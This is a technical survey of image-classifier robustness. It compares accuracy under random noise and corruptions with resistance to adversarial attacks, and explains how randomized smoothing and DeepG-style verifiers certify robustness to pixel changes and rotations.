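A classifier can be accurate in random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. If a small region of misclassified images lies very close to the clean image, an attack could succeed there, but random noise would almost never land in it. A smoothed classifier can turn accuracy in noise into a guarantee, but only for its own predictions, not for those of the classifier it is built from.

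### How closely real networks follow the formula

To test the linear prediction, Ford and colleagues increased the noise level σ for each test image until the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the image. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, searching up to a distance of 1. The networks included ordinary and noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

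For most test images, the distance to the nearest error PGD found was close to the prediction, though the true distance may be somewhat shorter. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction. Its errors were farther away than expected from its accuracy in noise, so a noise test would have underestimated its resistance to attack.

For any network with a given error rate in noise, the isoperimetric bound limits how far errors can be from noisy images. All five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so adversarial training could move errors much farther away only by reducing the error rate in noise, which it did.

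The prediction can be wrong for a single image, because the rate of one kind of error in noise doesn't determine the distance to the nearest error of another kind. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur.

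An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception to the pattern. It resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its input. For example, if a network treats every pixel value above 0.5 as white, changes of up to 0.3 have no effect on purely black or white pixels, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 still pushes about 5% of the black pixels over the threshold.

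### Does adversarial training help with corruptions?

If errors in noise and errors under attack have the same cause, training against one should also reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and found that adversarial training improved accuracy. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported that it greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) traced part of the disagreement to the training radius. The table gives accuracy averaged over the corruptions.

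| Experiment | Test | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Kireev and colleagues, radius 1/255 | CIFAR-10-C | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues, radius 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues, best radius | ImageNet-C, 100 classes | 47.5% | 47.7% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 29.1% |
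| Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-152 | ImageNet-C | 45.0% | 35.0% |

A larger radius lowers clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, about 15 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. On corrupted images, it kept 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on these images was therefore ten points lower mostly because it was worse at classification in general.

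The averages also combine large gains with large losses. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 59.3% to 82.8%, but lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%. The half-space formula applies to Gaussian noise, and we have no reason to expect it to hold for a loss of contrast.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) based their conclusion in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* on similar gains and losses. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad ImageNet classes, such as birds and dogs, and tested them on ten kinds of alteration. Each score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

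| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) | Training on all ten alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Shifts | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the ten alterations | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Adversarial training left the mean unchanged, and training on the ten alterations gave almost no resistance to attack. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. That is true of this average, but adversarial training would have raised the average if the list had included more kinds of noise and fewer changes of colour or position. The gain was large on Gaussian noise, where Ford and colleagues' argument applies. The score for shifts fell, which fits the earlier finding that ℓ∞ training doesn't protect networks against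 rotations and shifts.

### Does noise training help against attacks?

Training with random noise helps against very weak attacks. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on images with strong Gaussian noise, which raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. Under an ℓ∞ attack that could change each pixel value by at most a quarter of a brightness step, its accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1%, compared with 58.5% for an adversarially trained network. That limit is one-sixteenth of the radius that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

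Kireev and colleagues explain why training on noisy images gives limited protection. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same length, so the training images lie on a thin shell around each original. Training minimises the average loss on that shell but does not constrain the loss inside it, where an attack takes place. The researchers trained one CIFAR-10 network entirely on images with noise at σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest at a noise level just below 0.05 and higher for weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half of each training batch clean can remove this effect.

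With enough data, noise training can work much better. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-generated drawings of curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. It correctly classified 98.75% of clean drawings but only 12.9% of those under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.15. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 during training raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.8%.

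The half-space formula suggests that this attack was fairly easy to resist. With a flat boundary at a distance of 0.15, the error rate at σ = 0.08 is 3%, so near-perfect accuracy in noise would be enough to resist the attack. Kindermans and Staats also doubled the width and height of the drawings and the size of the attack, which keeps the change per pixel the same. Accuracy fell to 88.5%, and they don't expect the defence to keep working as images get larger.

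### PRBench

In *PRBench*, a broader comparison of training methods, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets, using ten network designs and 13 methods. They measured accuracy under attack and success under random changes of up to a given size per pixel value. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform random noise of up to 0.03 (about eight brightness steps) and 0.12 (about 31).

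| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise score, 0.03 | Noise score, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

AT-PR uses attacks to find errors surrounded by many other errors, and trains on those. Adversarial training improved robustness to both attacks and random noise, while training on random noise improved only the noise scores. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their comparisons. They concluded that adversarial training generally also makes classifiers robust to random changes, but that training on random changes does not generally make them robust to attacks.

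The half-space formula predicts this asymmetry. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017. If an image fails under 0.9% of such noise samples, a flat boundary would be 0.041 away. If all input values had equal weight, an attacker could cross that boundary by changing each value by a fifth of a brightness step, so a noise score of 99.1% is compatible with failure under almost any attack. On the same assumptions, an image that withstands changes of eight steps per value would be at least 1.74 from the boundary. This distance is 25 standard deviations even for the stronger noise, so random noise would almost never make the image fail.

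Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The noise scores leave out this loss because they count only the images that a network classifies correctly when clean. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that the network gets right in noise. For the weaker noise, this share is 93% with ordinary training and 84% with adversarial training; for the stronger noise, it is 45% and 80%. Adversarial training is therefore a good way to prepare for strong noise, but the ordinary network makes fewer errors in mild noise.

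### Correlations across networks

*PRBench* shows the average effects of different training methods, not whether a network's score on one test predicts its score on the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, assembled 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, and ran more than 60,000 evaluations. They attacked both the original test images and different versions of them, including corrupted ones.

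For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack on the original images predicted accuracy under attack on corrupted images very well. A straight line explained 98% of the variation between networks when results were averaged over the corruptions, and 86% for Gaussian noise alone. But both accuracies were measured under attack. When only one of the two sets of images was attacked, the accuracies had no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet.

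Even the strong correlation had exceptions. One network had 61.0% accuracy under attack on the original images, but its accuracy fell by 46 points when the attack started from images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of nine points.

Most of the networks in *OODRobustBench* were built to resist attacks, which may hide a correlation that would appear in a more varied group. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 ImageNet networks with varied designs and training. They used AutoAttack at radii of a quarter, a half and one brightness step, which were small enough that the networks' scores spread out. Average performance on a group of tests that included distorted images, such as ones with reduced contrast, explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack. At the largest radius, the relationship was no longer statistically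 significant. Some individual tests correlated positively with accuracy under attack and others negatively.

Corruption accuracy can also change a lot without any change in resistance to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that progressively narrowed one internal layer of vision transformers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack was low throughout. Accuracy under attack had little room to fall, however, which weakens this evidence.

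### Using a noise test in place of an attack

Two networks from *OODRobustBench* show what could happen if someone chose a classifier by its accuracy on altered images. Their developers trained them to handle corruptions, and they appear here beside the network with the highest accuracy under attack. Accuracy on altered images weights corrupted images and natural variants of CIFAR-10 equally.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered images | Accuracy under attack |
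|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption-trained, 2021 | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Corruption-trained, by Kireev and colleagues | 94.8% | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Highest accuracy under attack | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both corruption-trained networks are more accurate than the attack-resistant one on corrupted images, but they fail almost completely under attack. Either is a better choice for someone who expects fog and sensor noise but no attacker, though choosing by attack score alone would favor the attack-resistant network.

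A noise test can still help expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise. These defences, which included JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to fewer levels, had seemed to resist attacks only because they hid the gradient. None improved accuracy in the noise, so this quick test would have given their developers reason to be suspicious. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the adversarially trained MNIST network would also have looked suspicious, despite its better resistance to small changes.

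## What can random samples guarantee?

Each noise row in an accuracy table uses one noisy copy of every test image. A tester can instead alter a single image at random many times, run the classifier on every copy and count the failures. This count gives an upper limit on how often random alterations of that image make the classifier fail. The count can also support a proof that no change below a certain size alters the answer, but the proof applies only to a different classifier that takes a vote over the noisy copies.

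### Bounding the failure rate

Suppose a classifier is right on all of n independent random alterations of an image. Its true failure rate p on that image could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A thousand draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such draws.

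If k of the n draws fail, the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the p that solves

Σⱼ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate is p. One failure in 1,000 draws gives a bound of 0.47%, and five failures give 1.05%.

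The bound is too low in at most 5% of such experiments. A tester who bounds the failure rates of 1,000 images separately should therefore expect up to 50 of the bounds to be too low. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 at once, the tester can replace 0.05 with 0.05/1,000, which raises the bound for a run without failures from 3/n to about 9.9/n.

All the draws must also come from the same image. Testing one noisy copy of each of 1,000 images bounds the average failure rate over images, but the classifier could still fail every time on one of those images.

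### Room for an attacker

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. If the classifier is right about a scene at 1,000 angles drawn uniformly at random between −30° and 30°, then with 95% confidence, the angles at which it fails make up less than 0.3% of the range, or 0.18° in total. Someone who tilts a phone at random will rarely hit them. But a camera bolted at one of those angles will fail on that scene every time, and an attacker who can choose the angle will look for them.

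A classifier can rarely fail under random pixel noise and still make an error close to the image. By the half-space formula, a failure rate of 0.3% at σ = 0.25 is compatible with an error only 0.69 away.

### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are much rarer than one in a million. Webb and colleagues therefore adapted multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. They measure how close each altered image x comes to failing by s(x), the highest score of any wrong label minus the correct label's score. The classifier fails when s(x) is zero or more. The method then works as follows:

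1. Draw 10,000 random alterations and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest values, and use the lowest value among them as a threshold.
3. Copy these survivors at random until there are 10,000 samples again.
4. Move each sample through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the threshold.
5. Return to step 2, until the threshold reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 40% of the samples fail after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. If the estimate drops below a chosen cut-off, the method stops and returns zero.

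Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification showed that 172 of 500 properties of this network had exceptions. Ten billion plain random samples found no exception for eight of the 172, while splitting found one for each. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, taking five to fifteen minutes per estimate.

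A failure probability can reveal changes in robustness that a yes-or-no proof would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked failures on 50 images while training an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Failures became rarer under random perturbations of up to 0.2, but under perturbations of up to 0.3 they began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

However, splitting gives an estimate rather than a bound, because the small random steps may not explore every region where the classifier fails. Cohen and colleagues decided against using it in their method because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee. Webb and colleagues also warn that it may be unsuitable against a capable attacker, since the errors the attacker needs may have a probability below the cut-off, or even zero. Zhang and colleagues mention more efficient estimators from 2023 that use the network's internal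 workings, but these also only estimate a probability under a chosen distribution.

### Turning votes into a certificate

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against attackers by changing the classifier. Let f be an ordinary "base" classifier and ε Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + ε) = c ) is highest

Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for g, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other label. Then g returns the same label for every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

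R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

For example, if σ = 0.25 and the lower bound on the top label's probability is 0.99, any other label has a probability of at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single pixel value by 148 brightness steps, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 0.4 of a step.

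The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. An attacker who adds δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. We know that f returns A on at least a share p_A of the original cloud, and we want to know the smallest share of the moved cloud on which f could return A.

The worst possible f would return B exactly where the move raises the density of copies most. At a point z, the density changes by the factor

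exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore returns B for everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The formal version of this step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) For this f, the probability of A in the moved cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius R the theorem gives when p_B = 1 − p_A. With more than two labels, the same argument shows that any other label's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the distance at which this upper bound equals the lower bound on the top label's probability.

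Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A particular classifier may still be more robust than its certificate shows. They construct a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer for every input, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius around one input.

### The sampling algorithm

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

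1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the guessed label.
3. Calculate the exact binomial lower bound p_A on that label's probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above ½, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the guessed label may have been the most common among the earlier copies partly by chance, so reusing them could make the lower bound too high. If 99,100 of the 100,000 new copies get the guessed label, the lower bound is 0.990 and the radius is again 0.58.

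Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns the most common label if it leads the runner-up by a statistically significant margin, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

An attacker can make the procedure abstain with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The proof rules out a wrong winner in the ideal vote, but it doesn't ensure that a finite sample will produce a clear winner.

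An attacker may already have changed an image before it reaches a deployed classifier. If the received image has a certificate of radius R and the original lies within that distance of it, the smoothed classifier gives both images the same label. The noise must be new each time and unknown to the attacker, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) specifies for its version of this setting.

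### One count, two guarantees

The next table shows what we can conclude with 99.9% confidence when f correctly labels every noisy copy of one image at σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Highest failure rate of the base classifier in this noise | Certified ℓ2 radius of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 0.95 |

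Taking a thousand times as many copies lowers the bound on the failure rate by a factor of nearly a thousand, but multiplies the radius by only 2.5. With 100,000 copies, no image can get a radius above 3.8σ, even if the base classifier never makes a mistake.

On a 224 × 224 colour image, the noisy copies lie about 97 away from the original, so the base classifier could misclassify the original itself, or many images near it, without affecting the vote or the certificate. The certified radius of 0.58 is also tiny compared with that distance. It is still large enough to matter because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in any one direction, so moving the image by 0.58 shifts the noisy copies by 2.3 standard deviations.

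A noise row can't replace the repeated sampling. Suppose one base classifier is right on 80% of the noisy copies of every image, while another is right on every copy of 80% of the images and no copy of the rest. Both score 80% in the noise row for σ = 0.25. With the first classifier, the algorithm can certify a radius of at most 0.21 for any image, so certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 0%. With the second, certified accuracy at that radius is 80%.

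Finally, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that don't rely on sampling, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, which is true by definition. It also argues that greater confidence would require many more noisy copies, which seems overstated. If all 100,000 copies agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies would restore it.

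### ImageNet results from 2019

Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the base classifier and trained it on noisy images, since an ordinary network would make too many errors on such images. They certified 500 ImageNet test images. The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
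| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros follow from the 3.8σ limit. (The paper's summary lists σ = 0.50 for radius 2.0, but this must be a mistake, since the limit for σ = 0.50 is 1.9.) More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls on clean images and at small radii. A developer has to choose σ before training the base classifier, because training it at a different noise level lowers certified accuracy.

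Certifying each image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 test images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours.

### Denoising before classifying

Later methods remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, usually to generate new ones. With this denoiser, the team could use an existing classifier without training it on noise, though further training on denoised images improved the results.

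In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser's errors produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that made these errors especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for the 2019 method, the 2022 method with further training, and the 2025 method.

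| ℓ2 radius | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but part of it comes from bigger networks. The 2025 method runs a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage point is one image, and the 74% has a standard error of 4.4 points. The one-point lead over the 2022 method at radius 2.0 is too small to be meaningful by itself, though the 2025 method leads at every radius.

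Other diffusion methods need even more computation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed one at 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image. They trained one network to both denoise and classify. This network beat the 2022 method's certified accuracy by 5.3% on average, and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

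### Cheaper certificates, weaker guarantees

Some methods reduce the number of noisy copies without weakening the guarantee, for example by stopping early when the vote is clear or using fewer copies for easy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead mathematically approximates how noise passes through the network, and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

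The fastest methods predict the vote instead of counting it. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained a second network to predict what share of the noisy copies would get each label. This made certification on CIFAR-10 nearly 600 times faster. But the method calculates the binomial bound as if the predicted votes were real, so the result is no longer a proof: the certified radius can be too large if the second network overestimates the top label's share.

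Park and colleagues add a safety margin to this idea. They compare predicted and sampled vote shares on a separate set of images, then choose an amount to subtract from every later prediction so that the reduced prediction rarely exceeds the true share. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of that from ordinary sampling, and the method took less computation overall after about 100,000 images.

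The margin is valid for new images from the same source as the comparison images, so it doesn't cover an image that an attacker has already altered. The predicting network is also an ordinary network that an attacker could fool, so the guarantee is weaker than one based on a new vote for each image.

Zargarbashi and colleagues allow for altered images, but their guarantee is an average over inputs. A quick check accepts or rejects each answer, and they set its strictness so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the check with a label that an attacker has changed. The 5% limit doesn't apply to each class or image separately, so all the failures could belong to one class of object.

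In an ImageNet test at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image and certified 70.1% of its answers. The quick check used one run, or 51 including the vote that chose the label, and approved 56.1%. Using full sampling on the answers the quick check rejected raised the approved share to 72.4% and the average number of runs to 829.

The same comparison includes a 2023 method that calculates its guarantee from the network's structure, without sampling. At radius 0.14, it had a certified accuracy of 35.0% with a single run per image, while smoothing had 56.1%. The networks differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a developer might give up for a fast guarantee that holds with certainty.

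### Weak results for ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies ℓ2 balls. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r√d, where d is the number of pixel values, so an ℓ2 certificate also covers a smaller ℓ∞ ball. Covering RobustBench's ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6, twice the largest in the table above. At radius 3.0, where certified accuracy is 29%, a certificate covers changes of only about two brightness steps to every pixel value. At radius 0.5, where certified accuracy is 74%, it covers changes of about a third of a step.

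The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6% of their CIFAR-10 sample at radius 1.0, which is equivalent to a change of between four and five brightness steps per value.

Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height lets both σ and the certified radius double, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But √d also doubles, so the certified change per pixel value stays the same.

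Other kinds of noise haven't solved the problem either. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a known barrier: for ℓ∞ and similar norms, the radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as the number of pixel values grows. In *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) list smoothing as the approach that scales to ImageNet, but with at most partial support for ℓ∞.

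## Can robustness to rotations and shifts be proved?

For shifts by whole pixels, a complete test is a proof, because there are finitely many possible pictures. Michaeli and Soudry, for example, tested all 169 circular shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Rotation angles form a continuous range, so testing every whole degree from −30° to 30° checks 61 angles and leaves infinitely many unchecked.

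Testing an image at two consecutive whole degrees of rotation doesn't rule out a wrong label at an angle between them. In a 224-pixel photograph, one degree of rotation moves a point at the edge by almost two pixels, so a white line one pixel wide can pass completely over an edge pixel between the two tests. The pixel goes from nearly black to white and back, but it is nearly black in both tests.

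If the software rotates an image by copying the nearest pixel instead of blending neighbours, it can produce only a finite number of different pictures, so a program can check each one. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) cites an earlier method that did this for rotations of up to 2° on ImageNet, taking 714 seconds per image. With the more common bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so a proof has to cover the whole range of angles at once.

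### Why a norm ball is too large

A slight change of camera angle can change every pixel. A norm ball that contains all the rotated pictures would therefore have to be so large that certifying it would be useless, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a rotation turns a single pixel from black to white. An ℓ∞ ball around the original image then needs a radius of 1 to include the rotated image, and a ball that large contains every possible image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because the ball around any image then contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives the grey image only one label, so it can't be right on both the whole ball around a cat image and the whole ball around a truck image.

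Giving each pixel its own range of values makes the set smaller but still treats the pixels as independent. The set therefore includes pictures that no rotation can produce, such as one in which a pixel has the value it takes at 0° and its neighbour has the value it takes at 5°. According to *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), even a small rotation can make these ranges too wide for effective verification.

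### Tying each pixel to the angle

DeepG, a method from 2019, keeps the pixels linked through the angle θ. For each pixel, it encloses the value g(θ) between two straight lines:

aθ + b ≤ g(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′, for every θ in the range

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, break the calculation into steps. For the lower line, they are:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles. Among the lines that stay at or below all these values, choose the one with the smallest average gap.
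2. Find a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how fast the gap r(θ) = g(θ) − aθ − b can change per degree.
3. Divide the range into intervals of width w. Inside an interval, the gap can't fall below its value at the midpoint minus L·w/2.
4. Find the lowest of these limits. If it is negative, lower the line by that amount.

For example, suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 at 0°, 1° and 2°. The best lower line for these values is 0.20 + 0.20θ, which touches the first and last. Suppose also that the pixel value is 0.05 above the line at both 0.5° and 1.5°, and that this gap changes by at most L = 0.3 per degree. With two intervals of width w = 1°, the gap is then at least 0.05 − L·w/2 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 everywhere. Lowering the line by 0.10, to 0.10 + 0.20θ, therefore makes it a valid lower bound at every angle between 0° and 2°. Intervals of 0.1° would reduce the safety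 margin L·w/2 from 0.15 to 0.015.

A verifier then carries the lines through the network, layer by layer. The difficulty is the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the verifier encloses the bend at zero between straight lines, and the upper line allows an output of 0.5 where the true output is 0. With inputs from −0.1 to 0.1, the error would be at most 0.05. These errors build up over the layers. At the end, the verifier certifies the image if

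the minimum over k ≠ y of [ lower bound on f_y − upper bound on f_k ] > 0

where f_y is the score of the correct label and f_k the score of another label. If the inequality fails, the image may still be safe, because the bounds also cover pictures and scores that can't occur. Splitting the angle range into pieces and verifying each piece separately tightens both the pixel lines and the ReLU bounds.

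### Super-DeepG

DeepG is precise but slow, because it solves an optimisation problem for every pixel and then repeatedly subdivides the range. Super-DeepG, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces both procedures with direct formulas. The best lower line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise it could be raised, so Super-DeepG calculates the best line through each sampled point and keeps the best one. It then uses equal intervals for the correction, which lets a graphics card process all the pixels in parallel.

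The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset, for networks that came with the original DeepG.

| Test | Width of pieces | Clean | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48.4 and 1.14 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.7 and 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift of up to 1 pixel each way | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.9 and 1.34 |
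| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.7 and 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.1 and 0.83 |

The second row has the largest speed-up, a factor of 526. Only part of this comes from the new formulas, because the new method ran on a graphics card and DeepG on an ordinary processor, where it was slower than in its original paper. DeepG can't use a graphics card, however, so its users would still see a large speed-up in practice if they switched.

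Super-DeepG also gave results on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where DeepG is too slow to use. It certified 18% of images against rotations within ±5° for a network that had no special training for rotations and a clean accuracy of 59%.

### A certified score also measures the verifier

The two MNIST rotation rows use the same network, images and range. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. The network classifies 98% of the upright images correctly, so no method could certify more. Worst-case accuracy lies between certified and clean accuracy, so it must also be 98% on these 100 images. With 6° pieces, Super-DeepG therefore failed to certify 12 images that the network classifies correctly at every angle in the range.

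Other verifiers give different scores for this network. PWL, from Batten and colleagues, uses several line segments for each bound instead of one. This follows a curved pixel value more closely but requires a slower solver. FGV, from 2022, calculates a range for each operation in the rotation formula. This is fast but gives loose ranges, so FGV compensates by using very narrow pieces.

| Verifier | Width of pieces | MNIST certified, ±30° | Seconds per image |
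|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

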